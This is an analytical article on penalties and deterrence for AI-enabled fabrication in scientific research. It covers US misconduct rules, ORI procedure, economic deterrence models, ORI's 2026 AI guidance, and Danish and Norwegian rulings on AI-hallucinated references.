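# Sanctions and deterrence for AI-enabled fabrication in scientific research

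## Research misconduct, its penalties and what AI changes

US federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Universities, journals, funding agencies and occasionally criminal courts punish it, with penalties ranging from retraction of a paper to prison. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or data on request, has made fabrication in particular much easier. A researcher who once had to invent a spreadsheet by hand or doctor a photograph can now ask a chatbot for plausible numbers, pictures and references, or for a whole manuscript. Nobody knows for certain whether the existing penalties discourage this, and most of the evidence about them comes from cases that did not involve AI.

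### What counts as misconduct

The two most important sets of US rules on research misconduct come from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The current HHS rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), covers research funded by the Public Health Service, a group of agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. NSF funds research across science, engineering, mathematics and education, and its rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Research Misconduct* (2021).

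The two agencies share their core definitions. Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification means tampering with materials, equipment or processes, or changing or leaving out data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism means taking someone else's ideas, processes, results or words without giving credit. Neither agency counts honest error or differences of opinion as misconduct.

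A finding of misconduct requires more than made-up data in a paper. The conduct must also depart significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community. HHS counts its funding agencies' policies among those practices, so a new NIH policy on AI can change what counts as a significant departure without any change to the HHS rule. The person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Whoever brings the case must prove it by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), a far lower standard than in a criminal trial. The accused must prove any defence they raise, and under the HHS rule, refusing to hand over records they claim to have counts as evidence against them.

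Intention and knowledge are fairly easy to grasp, since someone who types invented numbers into a table knows they are invented. Recklessness is harder. HHS defines it as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the Public Health Service. Its *State of Mind* (2026) advises universities that showing a researcher should have taken more care is not enough, unless the researcher knew of the risk in the particular circumstances. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Assessing Intent in Research Misconduct Investigations* (2021) sets a lower bar, under which someone who takes a risk without thinking or caring about the consequences is reckless "even if the subject did not fully realize the risk". The same careless act could therefore be misconduct on an NSF grant but not lead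 to a misconduct finding on an NIH grant.

Universities find these distinctions hard to apply. According to *Defining "recklessness" in research misconduct proceedings* (2023), they struggle most when the accused is a senior author who supervised the work but did not do it. They may have the same difficulty with AI, since an author who relies on a chatbot's output is in much the same position.

### One allegation, from complaint to appeal

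Daniel Andrade, a former cancer researcher at the University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center, recently went through the federal process. Retraction Watch's *U.S. ORI's first finding of 2026* (2026) reports that ORI found he had relabelled measurements from a cell line as measurements from organoids, miniature tissues grown in laboratories from patients' tumours. He gave the graph to a principal investigator, who put it in a grant application. He also spliced together panels from unrelated western blots, images in which proteins show up as dark bands. The false data went to NIH in two applications, in November 2019 and August 2020.

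The allegation against Andrade predates 2026, so by default the 2005 edition of the HHS rule governed how the university handled it. The 2024 edition sets the procedure for allegations received now.

Anyone can complain, by any means, to the university or to HHS. The university's research integrity officer then makes a quick assessment, from readily available information, of whether the allegation describes misconduct as the rule defines it, involves Public Health Service support, and is specific and credible enough to lead to evidence. If it meets all three criteria, the university must open an inquiry and secure the relevant records, where possible before or when it notifies the accused. The integrity officer or a committee of experts runs the inquiry, normally within 90 days, and decides only whether the allegation may have substance. The inquiry cannot end in a finding of misconduct.

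If the allegation warrants an investigation, the university must begin one within 30 days. A committee with scientific expertise examines the records and interviews the accused, the complainant and any witnesses it can reach. It then drafts a report, and the accused has 30 days to comment on it. The committee makes a recommendation, but an Institutional Deciding Official, who cannot also be the integrity officer, makes the final decision. The university has 180 days to complete these steps, though it can ask ORI for more time.

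The file then goes to ORI, which checks whether the university was thorough and fair. ORI can make its own finding and propose penalties in a charge letter, or it can seek a settlement. It can also decline to pursue the case, which means closing it without a finding of its own, even if the university found misconduct. The university's finding then still stands. The rule gives ORI no deadline for its review.

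A researcher who receives a charge letter has 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge within HHS. The judge reviews the existing record, which neither side has a right to add to, and decides only whether the findings and penalties are reasonable and free of material error. The ruling is a recommendation that the Assistant Secretary for Health can adopt, change or reject. The researcher can go to court only after the Assistant Secretary's decision. The contested findings and penalties have no force during the appeal.

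ORI proposed its penalties on 8 December 2025, and Andrade did not appeal within the 30 days allowed. ORI published the finding on 6 February 2026, more than five years after the later of the two applications. The university declined to give details of its investigation, so it is unclear when the complaint came in or which stages took the most time.

NSF cases pass through similar stages with similar time limits, but different people decide them. The NSF Office of Inspector General (2024) told researchers in a letter that it reviews the university's report, or occasionally investigates for itself, and then recommends a finding to NSF management. The agency's Deputy Director decides the case, and its Director hears appeals.

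### Who can impose which penalty

No single body controls all the penalties, and a researcher may face several of them from different directions.

| Penalty | Who can impose it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correction or retraction | The journal; federal agencies can also call for it | Amends the published paper or withdraws it |
| Reprimand or supervision | HHS, the NSF or the university | Puts the offence on file, or makes someone else vouch for the person's work |
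| Exclusion from advisory roles | HHS or the NSF | Keeps the person off the panels that judge other people's proposals |
| Suspension or termination of a grant | The funding agency | Cuts off the money for a current project |
| Dismissal | The employer | Ends the job |
| Loss of a degree | The university that awarded it | Removes the qualification |
| Debarment | A debarring official at a federal agency | Excludes the person from federal grants and contracts, usually for a fixed term |
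| Repayment | HHS can seek it; a court can order it | Returns grant money to the government |
| Prosecution | The Justice Department brings charges; a court convicts | Can end in a fine or prison |
| Submission ban | A journal, publisher or preprint server | Blocks new papers in that venue |

Preprint servers are websites that host papers before peer review, and one of the largest, arXiv, now uses bans against some misuse of AI.

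Debarment does not follow automatically from a misconduct finding. ORI cannot debar anyone, but it can refer a case to a separate HHS official, who follows separate regulations. HHS can pursue debarment whether or not it imposes other penalties. Investigators at either agency can refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department for prosecution. The department can also sue under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover money obtained from it through false claims.

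Funders can act sooner. Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* quote an NIH warning that if AI use comes to light after an award, NIH may refer the matter to ORI and, at the same time, disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or terminate the grant. Employers can also act quickly. *Shanghai University removes dean for fabricating data* (Zou, 2026) reported that the university removed the dean of a research institute and ended a postdoctoral researcher's employment about four months after their paper appeared in *Nature Nanotechnology*. The investigation had begun with questions raised online. Four months is much shorter than five years, but two cases are too few to compare the two systems.

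Under the HHS rule in the Federal Register, penalties have a "remedial" purpose, which is to protect public health, the research record and public money. When ORI decides how severe a penalty should be, it considers whether the person acted deliberately or recklessly, whether there was a pattern, how much damage followed and whether the person accepted responsibility. The rule's list of factors does not mention deterring other researchers. Penalties may still deter them, but HHS did not design the penalties around deterrence.

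### How a penalty can prevent misconduct

General deterrence is the effect of a penalty on people who have not been punished but might offend. Specific deterrence is its effect on the punished person's later conduct. Incapacitation prevents further offences by removing the opportunity, even if the offender still wants to commit them.

Andrade's penalties show how incapacitation, specific deterrence and general deterrence can mix. ORI required three years of supervision for any research he does with Public Health Service money, and barred him from advising the service for the same period. This is mostly incapacitation, though perhaps its effect is small, because he has worked for a company since 2021, according to the LinkedIn profile that Retraction Watch cites. The experience may also make him more careful, which would be specific deterrence. If a postdoc elsewhere reads about the case and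 decides not to splice any blots, that would be general deterrence. But this depends on the postdoc hearing of the case, and ORI published only two findings in all of 2025.

If researchers under debarment commit no further misconduct in federally funded work, the reason may be that they have no federal funds, and their record is not evidence of how debarment affects anyone else. Incapacitation also stops only one person at a time, after they have been caught, so it is a poor answer to AI tools that let anyone with a laptop produce convincing fabrications. If penalties are to limit that kind of fabrication, they will have to do so mostly through general deterrence.

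### Deliberate fabrication and unchecked output

False material from an AI system can reach a paper in two ways, which need separate names. The first, AI-assisted fabrication, is the deliberate use of AI to produce false data, images or papers that the author presents as genuine. For example, a postdoc who never ran an experiment could ask an image generator for a western blot with the expected bands and submit it as a result. Andrade needed real blots to cut up, but this postdoc would not. In *Studien mit KI gefälscht*, Pejakovic (2026) interviewed an expert about one suspected case, a study with more than 2,000 citations, but the use of AI to fake it has not been confirmed.

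Unchecked AI output is false material that an author included without checking it. A typical example is a hallucinated reference, an AI-generated citation to a work that does not exist. The University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?* describes a Danish case from February 2025 in which a research application contained several. The national misconduct board decided that the references were fabrication but found no misconduct by the applicants, who had not written those sections themselves and had followed their institution's review guidelines. The board saw neither intent nor gross negligence. Carelessness is not always a defence, though. Three months later the same board found that Hans Bonde, then a professor at the University of Copenhagen, had committed misconduct over ten fictitious passages and references in a manuscript. He disputes the ruling and has asked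 the board to reopen the case.

In *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, Kayte Spector-Bagdady, a scholar at the University of Michigan, says that AI could increase unintentional fabrication, falsification and plagiarism.

Penalties affect the two kinds of conduct differently. The postdoc with the fake blot chose to deceive, and the risk of losing a career can influence that choice. The author with the fake reference never decided to deceive anyone, so a threat against fabricators doesn't seem to them to apply. A penalty might still affect a smaller decision, whether to spend an hour looking up the references, but only if it applies to the failure to check.

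ORI's penalties mostly do not apply to an author who never considered the risk of AI fabrication, because that author is not reckless in ORI's sense. A hallucinated reference may also not count as fabricated data, according to the summary of ORI's August 2026 AI guidance in the University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*. Journal editors, however, can retract a paper or turn away its author without proving anyone's state of mind. In May 2026, NIH (2026) reminded researchers to review references carefully and confirm that the information was accurate. Anyone who has read that reminder will struggle to argue that they didn't know about the risk.

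However, a fabricator can pretend to have been careless. "The chatbot made it up" is a believable excuse because it is so often true. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) suggests ways to test such a claim. Investigators can ask whether the error was a one-off, whether it was scientifically plausible, and whether most of the errors pushed the data towards the hypothesis. The last test is probably somewhat less reliable when AI is involved, because a chatbot asked to support a claim will tend to support it, so honest mistakes may also favour the hypothesis.

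Provenance records look more useful. These are raw instrument files, logs, earlier versions and other evidence of where data or an image came from. A researcher whose software garbled a real image can usually produce the original, but a postdoc who never ran the experiment would have to fake one.

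## What deterrence theory predicts when fabrication becomes cheap

Most economic theories of punishment descend from a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, who treated crime as a choice between a gain and a risky loss. By the same reasoning, a researcher fabricates when the gain, less the cost of making the fake, is bigger than the expected penalty plus the discomfort of cheating:

b − k > p·s·d·L + m

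| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| b | Gain from the fake | 10 |
| k | Cost of making it | 4 without AI, 0.5 with AI |
| p | Chance of detection | To be worked out, together with s |
| s | Chance of a penalty once detected | To be worked out, together with p |
| d | Discount for delay | 0.62 |
| L | Loss if penalised | 100 |
| m | Moral cost | 0 |

The expected penalty is the product of p, s, d and L, so it is close to zero if any one of them is. The moral cost is separate, so someone whose moral cost exceeds the net gain won't fabricate even if nobody ever checks. That presumably describes many researchers, and penalties matter for the rest.

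### What happens when the fake gets cheaper

The numbers in the table are illustrative. A fake paper is worth 10 to its author and takes 4 units of effort to make, for a net gain of 6. The penalty is a lost career, valued at 100, but it arrives five years later, which is roughly the gap between Andrade's second grant application and ORI's published finding. Someone who discounts the future at 10% a year treats that loss as about 62 today (100 divided by 1.1 five times). To deter them, the combined chance of detection and punishment, p·s, must exceed 6/62, or about 9.7%.

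If AI cuts the cost of the fake to 0.5, the net gain rises to 9.5, and p·s must exceed about 15.3%. If 30% of fakes are detected and a third of those lead to a penalty, p·s is 10%, which would have been just enough before AI but is now well below the threshold.

Raising the loss from 100 to about 158 would restore the old threshold without catching more people, but this is difficult if the penalty is already the end of a career. Punishing faster would also work. With no delay, the threshold falls to 9.5%, slightly below where it started.

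AI's effect here depends on how hard the fake was to make before. If the old cost was 1, the threshold rises only from 14.5% to 15.3%. Typing invented numbers into a spreadsheet was never hard, so AI may not make it much more tempting. AI should matter more for a convincing set of images or a whole manuscript. Even if fakes cost nothing, the threshold in this example would be 16.1%, so most of the effect on a single paper has already happened by the time the cost falls to 0.5.

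### Fifty fakes and one career

When fabrication takes little effort, an author can produce many fake papers. Suppose each one carries a 2% risk of detection, independent of the others. The chance of being caught at least once is about 10% for 5 papers and 64% for 50. But a career can be lost only once, so each further fake adds less to the risk of losing it. The first adds 2 percentage points and the fiftieth about 0.7, because by then there is a good chance that an earlier paper has already been detected. The gain from each paper need not shrink, so the incentive to stop can weaken as the number of fakes grows.

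A penalty that deters a single fake may therefore fail to deter a batch. With the figures from the AI example and a 20% chance that each fake is detected and punished, one fake isn't worth producing, since the expected penalty is 12.4 and the net gain only 9.5. Four fakes are worth producing, with an expected penalty of 36.7 and a net gain of 38. At the old production cost, the author would have needed nine fakes to come out ahead, so AI makes the worthwhile batch smaller as well as easier to produce.

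This arithmetic depends on the author keeping the gains from the other papers after being caught. Often the author won't, because one exposed fake gives investigators a reason to examine everything else the person has published. With fifty papers, they also have more to compare. If journals retract them all, the loss grows with the number of fakes, and the advantage of fabricating many papers shrinks.

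It shrinks less for a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts, data or authorship. Its customers risk their own reputations and careers, while the people who run it may have no academic career to lose.

### Somebody has to do the checking

The chance of detection, which we have treated as fixed so far, depends on whether other people check. *The Economics of Scientific Misconduct* (Lacetera and Zirulia, 2011) models that choice. An author picks a radical or an incremental project, and only the author knows whether it succeeds. If it fails, the author can give up or fake the result. If a journal publishes the paper, a reader decides whether to check it, and a check always exposes a fake. The model assumes that faking takes no effort or money, which is closer to the truth now than it was in 2011.

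When exposing fraud brings too little reward for the effort, no reader checks and every failed project becomes a fake paper. When the reward is high enough, readers check some of the time, settling on a rate at which an author with a failed project gains nothing on average by faking. That rate is B/(B + g), where B is the author's benefit from publication and g is the author's loss if caught.

Under this formula, readers check fewer papers when penalties are heavier. If the benefit is 10 and the loss is also 10, they check half of the papers. If the loss rises to 90, they check only a tenth. The amount of faking doesn't change, because in this equilibrium it depends on the readers' costs and rewards. With less checking, more of the fakes escape.

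Scientists probably don't behave quite like this. Few readers are likely to know what penalty an author faces, let alone skip a check because of it. But the model shows how much a penalty's effect depends on other people's willingness to check.

Heavier penalties deter fabrication better when the checker is obliged to check. Lacetera and Zirulia also considered editors who commit to checking a fixed share of accepted papers at random. If that share is at least B/(B + g), nobody fakes, and a heavier penalty lowers the required share. With a benefit (B) of 10 and a loss (g) of 100, the required share is about 9%. Checking too few papers can increase undetected fraud, because readers who think an editor may already have checked a paper are less inclined to check it themselves. At the time, *Nature Immunology* was checking one randomly chosen paper per issue, while the *Journal of Cell Biology*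 was checking every accepted manuscript, mostly for image manipulation.

Easier checking is not guaranteed to help either, since authors can move to work that nobody checks. In one of the paper's numerical examples, an author responds to easier checking by switching from radical to incremental research, and the probability of an undetected fake rises from 24% to 27%. If authors stay with the same kind of research, easier checking never raises that probability.

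The model also implies that known cases are a poor guide to unknown ones. Because readers trust famous scientists and ignore minor results, fraud in both kinds of work can be more common yet detected less often. An AI-generated paper with a dull, plausible finding is a good example of such a minor result.

*Above a Swamp* (Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia, 2015) likewise treats checking and criticism as work that takes time and effort, just like producing new findings. If AI makes new findings much easier to produce but criticism only a little easier, scientists have even less reason to check someone else's data.

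### Cheap to generate, expensive to verify

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) argues that the central problem is now the imbalance between the effort of producing a paper and the effort of verifying it. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise, labour and time, and that effort filtered out a lot of unreliable work. AI has removed much of that filter without making verification comparably easier. An author produces a paper once, but every reviewer and reader who wants to know whether its claims hold has to work through the evidence again. The system copes only while the effort of checking a paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the research community's capacity.

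In the inequality, the production cost k falls for each fake, and the detection chance p may fall for all of them because the same checkers have more to check. Estimating how much p falls requires experiments and case records, not just the cost argument.

One objection is that AI can also check papers. Ma replies that paper mills and careless authors can keep using unreliable tools no matter how good the best ones become. He adds that a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a better verifier still has to check papers one at a time. The second reply seems weaker, since a journal could also run an automated checker on thousands of papers.

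A better reason for doubt is that some fakes contain nothing for a checker to find. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that a convincing appearance is evidence only if genuine results look convincing more often than false ones. If 90% of genuine results and 10% of false ones look convincing, a convincing look multiplies the odds that a result is genuine by nine. If AI raises the share of false results that look convincing to 90%, a convincing look no longer changes those odds.

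Their paper is about false positives in general, including honest ones, but the point applies directly to fraud. They also show that nothing done to a result after the original measurement can add information about the thing measured. A brilliant AI reviewer with only a finished figure may spot inconsistencies, but if there are none, it would need a provenance record to tell whether the experiment took place.

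### When other people cheat

The moral cost m may not stay fixed either. Le Maux, Necker and Rocaboy (2016), in *Cheat or Perish?*, propose that cheating feels less bad when more of one's colleagues do it. They tested the idea with a 2010–2011 survey that asked 934 economists about their satisfaction with life and about 18 questionable practices, from selective citation to fabricating data.

Economists who admitted to more misbehaviour were slightly less satisfied. The gap was widest among those who thought misconduct affected little of the research in top journals, and it was no longer statistically significant among those who thought misconduct was common. This is weak support, because the direct test of whether the gap depends on beliefs about colleagues was not statistically significant, and a survey like this can't show that cheating caused the dissatisfaction. Most of the practices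 were also much milder than fabrication.

Le Maux and colleagues built a model on this idea that is still useful for thinking about AI. In it, less productive researchers choose between honest work for low pay and cheating for high pay, with some risk of a sanction. Each has a personal level of integrity and feels peer pressure not to cheat, which weakens as the share of cheats in the previous generation grows. Higher rewards for publishing therefore lead some people to cheat for the money, which weakens the peer pressure on the next generation and increases cheating further.

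When peer pressure depends strongly enough on how other people behave, the model has two stable outcomes: either nobody in this group cheats or everybody does. With the illustrative parameter values for this case, the tipping point is about 49%. Cheating dies out if a smaller share of the group cheats, and spreads to everyone if a larger share does.

The precise figure means nothing outside the model, but the mechanism is more worrying because easier fabrication could trigger it in the same way as higher pay. If AI tempts a few more people to fabricate, fabrication may also feel more normal to those who would otherwise have refused. News of a researcher losing a job over AI-generated data may make fabrication seem riskier to others, but a constant stream of such stories may convince them that everyone is doing it.

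### Certainty, severity and speed

In the inequality, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the loss. But *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of the evidence on crime, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. The certainty of punishment depends on the probabilities that police catch the offender, that prosecutors then bring charges, that a court convicts and that it imposes a sentence. Nearly all the evidence concerns the first of these. It supports raising p, but it gives little reason to think that raising s, by making punishment more automatic after detection, would work as well.

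Severity still matters up to a point. In one randomised trial that Nagin describes, people with unpaid court fines were much more likely to pay when threatened with imminent jail, even for a short time. But making long sentences longer achieves little. Offenders in California with two "strikes", who faced at least 25 years in prison for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group with one, but the cost of imprisoning people for that long probably far exceeded the benefit. In Florida, offending did not fall noticeably when young people turned 18 and became liable to adult penalties.

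One explanation for why certainty matters is that getting caught is itself a punishment. Friends, family and employers may react to an arrest whatever the court later decides. A scientist whose images attract public accusations could easily face similar reactions long before a university reaches a finding.

Reputational damage that comes immediately with detection would considerably lower the detection rate needed to deter fabrication. In the AI example, if a third of detected fakes lead to a formal penalty, the detection rate would have to exceed about 46% to deter. If half of the loss is immediate reputational damage, about 16% is enough. However, people who are wrongly accused would also suffer this damage.

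The evidence on speed is thinner. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) ranks speed second, behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin is more doubtful, pointing out that people may rationally want to get a punishment over with. But a researcher who keeps a salary and a laboratory for five extra years benefits from delay, so the discount in the worked example is plausible, though the 10% rate is a guess.

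Even the certainty of punishment has modest effects. Tyler cites a study of drug laws in which differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. He also reports the criminologist Raymond Paternoster's suggestion that risks below about 30% have little or no influence on behaviour. If that held for scientists, 9.7% and 15.3% would both be too low to deter many of them, and penalties would have been failing before AI arrived.

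People respond to the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences until drivers realised they were still unlikely to be caught. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* reviews research on how accurately people judge the likelihood and size of penalties, and finds that the average citizen estimates these poorly, while groups more prone to offending do better. By analogy, a first-time fabricator might overestimate the danger, but someone who has already published ten fake papers has a fair idea of how closely anyone checks.

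### Are scientists like other offenders?

Penalties may deter scientists more than they deter most offenders. According to Tyler, deterrence works better for crimes committed for economic gain than for crimes of passion, and inventing a dataset usually takes some planning. *Is Deterrence Effective?* (Dolling, Entorf and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis of 700 studies, found the strongest deterrent effects for minor crimes, administrative offences and breaches of informal norms. Research misconduct is more like these than like murder. *The Empirical Status of Deterrence Theory* (Pratt, Cullen and colleagues, 2006), also a meta-analysis, suggests that perceptions of punishment may matter most for white-collar crime.

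But the evidence on white-collar offenders is inconsistent. *How to Punish a Corporation* describes a review of 116 studies of corporate crime, in which Sally Simpson and colleagues found no consistent deterrent effect of punitive sanctions on individuals or companies. The evidence on inspections was too mixed to support a clear conclusion.

Much of the case for certainty of punishment also comes from policing, where a visible officer can stop a crime before it happens. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. Fabrication is probably more like fraud than robbery, because nobody patrols laboratories.

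Penalties may also weaken people's other reasons for being honest. Tyler argues that people obey rules more because they regard the authority behind them as legitimate than because they fear punishment, and that heavy reliance on sanctions can erode their sense of duty. Fair procedures seem to reduce the damage. A harsh but arbitrary crackdown on AI use in research could therefore raise L while lowering m, and the total might not rise. None of these studies tested AI-assisted fabrication, so they can suggest which penalties might deter it but not how strongly.

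### Authors who never meant to cheat

The inequality fits unchecked AI output poorly, because the researchers who use such output never decide to fabricate anything. Lacetera and Zirulia leave these researchers out by assuming that an honest mistake can always be told from fraud. Ma includes them, because negligent papers take up reviewers' time just as fraudulent ones do.

A careless author's decision whether to check needs a different model. In a simple version, the author skips the check if the effort outweighs the expected penalty for an error, which now depends on how likely the author thinks an error is. Suppose, again for illustration, that the effort of checking the references is equivalent to a loss of 0.1, an immediate penalty is a loss of 20, and a false reference has a 10% chance of leading to that penalty. An author who thinks there is a 1% chance that the chatbot invented something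 expects to lose 0.02 by not checking and skips the check, while one who puts the chance at 10% expects to lose 0.2 and checks.

The penalty is the same in both cases, and only the author's opinion of the chatbot differs. A clear warning about hallucinated references could therefore do more than a heavier sanction, at least for authors who trust the chatbot too much. Many careless authors probably don't fit even this model, because they never weigh the risk at all. Making references easier to check may work better for them, for instance with a tool that looks up every reference before submission and flags the ones it can't find.

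## How misconduct rules and rulings treat AI

A fabricator loses little from detection unless a rule covers the conduct and someone can prove the rule was broken. Both conditions are part of s in the inequality, the chance of a penalty once a fake is detected.

Deliberate AI-assisted fabrication easily meets the first condition, because the US federal definition of fabrication does not depend on the method. The postdoc who submits a computer-generated western blot has fabricated a result. Unchecked AI output is harder to classify, and regulators and misconduct boards disagree most about hallucinated references. The Danish, Norwegian and Swedish cases below that involve known or suspected AI use all concern references or text, not AI-generated data or images, so they give little idea of how a board would handle the postdoc's blot.

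### ORI's guidance of August 2026

In August 2026 the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) issued guidance for universities whose misconduct cases involve generative AI. The guidance created no new offence. A university must still prove everything it would in any other misconduct case, according to *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, an article from the consulting firm Ankura. ORI does not require universities to write AI policies, but it expects that such policies may help committees decide cases.

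A committee cannot base a finding on an AI detector alone. It can treat the detector's result as a lead, but it then has to establish whether the researcher did the work described in the paper. This caution seems right. Detectors make mistakes, and even a perfect detector of AI text would show only that a chatbot wrote a paragraph, while NIH accepts the use of AI for editing and polishing where journals and institutions allow it. A perfect image detector would be more useful, because there is no innocent reason to include a generated western blot among experimental results. ORI sets no threshold for a detector's reliability, so each committee has to decide how much weight to give a tool.

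Other evidence may be hard to find. Ankura points out that prompts and outputs can be on personal devices, in browser sessions or on a software company's servers, and that ORI does not specify which of these universities should preserve. Under the HHS rule, destroying records is evidence of misconduct only if the accused did it intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegation. Refusing to hand over records that the accused claims to have also counts as evidence. A postdoc who deleted the chat on the day they made the fake, and now blames a disk failure for the missing instrument files, seems to fall outside both provisions. The committee would have to rely on other evidence, such as the instrument's log or what others in the laboratory remember.

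ORI encourages researchers to explain how they used generative AI, and an accurate explanation may help them defend against some allegations. A committee can still find misconduct if the disclosed use departs significantly from accepted practice. This is reasonable, because a reader told only that "the authors used AI tools" would not know that a particular table is invented. Researchers who label simulated data as simulated are in a different position because they don't report the data as real.

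ORI takes a narrow view of when a hallucinated reference counts as fabrication. Fabrication under the HHS rule concerns data or results, and a reference is often neither. The exception is work in which the references form part of the data, such as a literature review. If a review pools the results of 30 clinical trials and one of the trials doesn't exist, its invented result changes the average, so the authors have reported made-up data. Citing the same non-existent trial in the opening paragraph of a laboratory paper may not be fabrication.

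### What NIH and NSF added

Three months before ORI's guidance, staff from NIH and ORI published a reminder about AI that sounded stricter. They wrote that presenting non-existent, AI-generated references as real "could constitute data fabrication". The two documents do not strictly contradict each other, because "could" leaves room for ORI's distinction. But a researcher who read only the reminder would probably conclude that any invented reference is risky, while one who read only the guidance might stop worrying about invented references in the introduction. The August guidance is more useful to a misconduct committee because it explains when an invented reference counts as misconduct.

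The reminder is clearer about data and images. Its examples of possible misconduct include generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained them another way, and altering images with AI without full disclosure. The postdoc's blot fits the first example almost exactly.

UC Irvine's *National Science Foundation Policy Supplements* reports that NSF's grant guide has new wording, effective 8 December 2025, that defines misconduct to include fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed through other people, entities or tools, including AI-based ones. This rules out the defence that the software did the fabricating and the researcher merely used it. It would also cover a researcher who buys invented data from a paper mill.

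The change is probably modest in practice. The defence was already weak, because using image-editing software does not excuse someone who forges an image. The new words appear in the grant guide, but NSF still describes the definition in its misconduct regulation without them. They also do not change the required state of mind, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

### Two Danish rulings

The Danish Board on Research Misconduct (Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed) decides the country's most serious misconduct cases. It can find a researcher guilty of misconduct only if the fabrication was intentional or grossly negligent and had more than minor importance for the research. *Årsberetning 2025* (2026), the board's annual report, gives the reasons for the two rulings on AI-generated references.

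The February 2025 case concerned a grant application from a group of 20 partners. An outside consulting firm was responsible for the application and for writing its introduction, which contained eight fictitious references produced with generative AI. The application did not disclose the use of AI. The board called hallucination a known problem with AI tools and held that producing and using fictitious references without disclosure is fabrication, but it cleared the applicants, partly because of the consulting firm's role.

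Eight references were fabricated, but no researcher was found guilty of fabricating them. That outcome seems fair to the people involved, but it could create a bad incentive, because a group that pays a consultant to write its introduction may be safer from a misconduct finding than one that writes its own. NSF's wording on other people and entities would close part of this gap, but NSF would still need to show that the researchers were at least reckless.

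In the May 2025 case, the introduction to Hans Bonde's manuscript contained ten fictitious passages and references, including a reference to a non-existent work by "John Doe". According to University Post's *Embattled Hans Bonde seeks to reopen landmark AI ruling* (2026), the journal's editor discovered the errors and Bonde withdrew the manuscript. He admitted a mistake and said he had been under personal pressure and stress. The board replied that it generally gives such circumstances no weight, and found him at least grossly negligent.

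In both cases, the false references appeared in an introduction, the authors did not disclose the use of AI, and the board classed the references as fabrication. The main difference was that Bonde was responsible for his own text, while the researchers in the February case had relied on someone else's. The University Post reports that the board also considered the number of false items and Bonde's long experience.

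The board found gross negligence, so it had to decide whether Bonde's fabrication mattered to the research. It concluded that the false passages were not entirely peripheral, since an introduction influences the design of a study. This reasoning looks weak here. The manuscript was an English adaptation of an article Bonde had already published in Danish, so the invented references can hardly have influenced the design of the original work.

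### Are references data?

Danish law defines fabrication as the undisclosed construction of data or the substitution of fictitious data. Rasmus Grønved Nielsen, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, argues in a legal opinion for Bonde that "data" generally means the material under study, such as measurements or historical sources. His reading, which is close to ORI's position, excludes literature that an author cites only as background.

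Thomas Riis, another law professor at Copenhagen, disagrees. He told the University Post that the preparatory works to the Danish act call for a broad reading of "data" that includes every undisclosed construction, and the board relied on the same reading. If the preparatory works are as explicit as Riis says, he probably has the better argument about Danish law, although an ordinary reader would understand the word as Nielsen does.

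Bonde's second request to reopen the case is based on Nielsen's opinion. The board rejected his first request, made in September 2025, two months later because he had presented no new information. His lawyer, Jonas Christoffersen, concedes that the second contains no new facts either. Besides the argument about data, Christoffersen says that such a serious finding needed a firmer basis and that the mistake was not serious enough. He also says the board should have considered Bonde's mental state, which a doctor and a psychologist had documented. He wants the university's own committee to decide whether the mistake was merely questionable research practice. If the board refuses again, Bonde can go to court.

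The argument about seriousness is probably his best. In December 2025 the board considered a doctoral thesis with 38 instances of plagiarism and found no misconduct, largely because most were in a background chapter rather than the author's own analysis. Bonde's ten passages were also background. The board could reply that plagiarised text may at least be true, while an invented source misleads readers about what other researchers have found, but Christoffersen thinks plagiarism is worse.

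He also argues that references as absurd as Bonde's would never have survived peer review. Riis rejects this argument, which would make an odd rule because it would most protect authors who had checked the least.

The ruling's effect on other researchers is hard to judge. The board publishes its decisions without names, Bonde had left the university before the ruling, and his identity became public only when the newspaper *Kristeligt Dagblad* reported it. That publicity may well have deterred other researchers more than the decision itself, but it came long after the offence.

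### Norway and Sweden

In March 2026 Norway's national committee for investigating research misconduct reached a different result on similar facts. Granskingsutvalget's *Uttalelse i klagesak*, its ruling on the appeal, concerns six fictitious references in two articles by a doctoral candidate and the candidate's supervisor, a professor. Their institution's integrity committee had found both guilty of misconduct. It thought AI was clearly the most probable source of the references and rejected the authors' explanation that repeated revisions, translation and language editing were to blame. The candidate denied using AI.

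The national committee cleared the professor, concluding that the false references breached the norms of good citation, but not seriously enough for misconduct. It could not establish how the errors had arisen, but that was not why the appeal succeeded. In its view, making up data or information is central to fabrication, while false references in an introduction are usually a borderline case. They become clear fabrication if the claims they support have no basis in real literature, or if they distort what is already known. In this case, the authors replaced four of the references with real ones, removed the other two, and had to change only one word of the text.

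The replacement test is practical, and it separates a garbled citation from a false claim about the field. But it may be too lenient on authors who rely on chatbots. A chatbot's claims about a field are often commonplace, so an author who had read none of the literature could probably find real support for most of them after someone complained.

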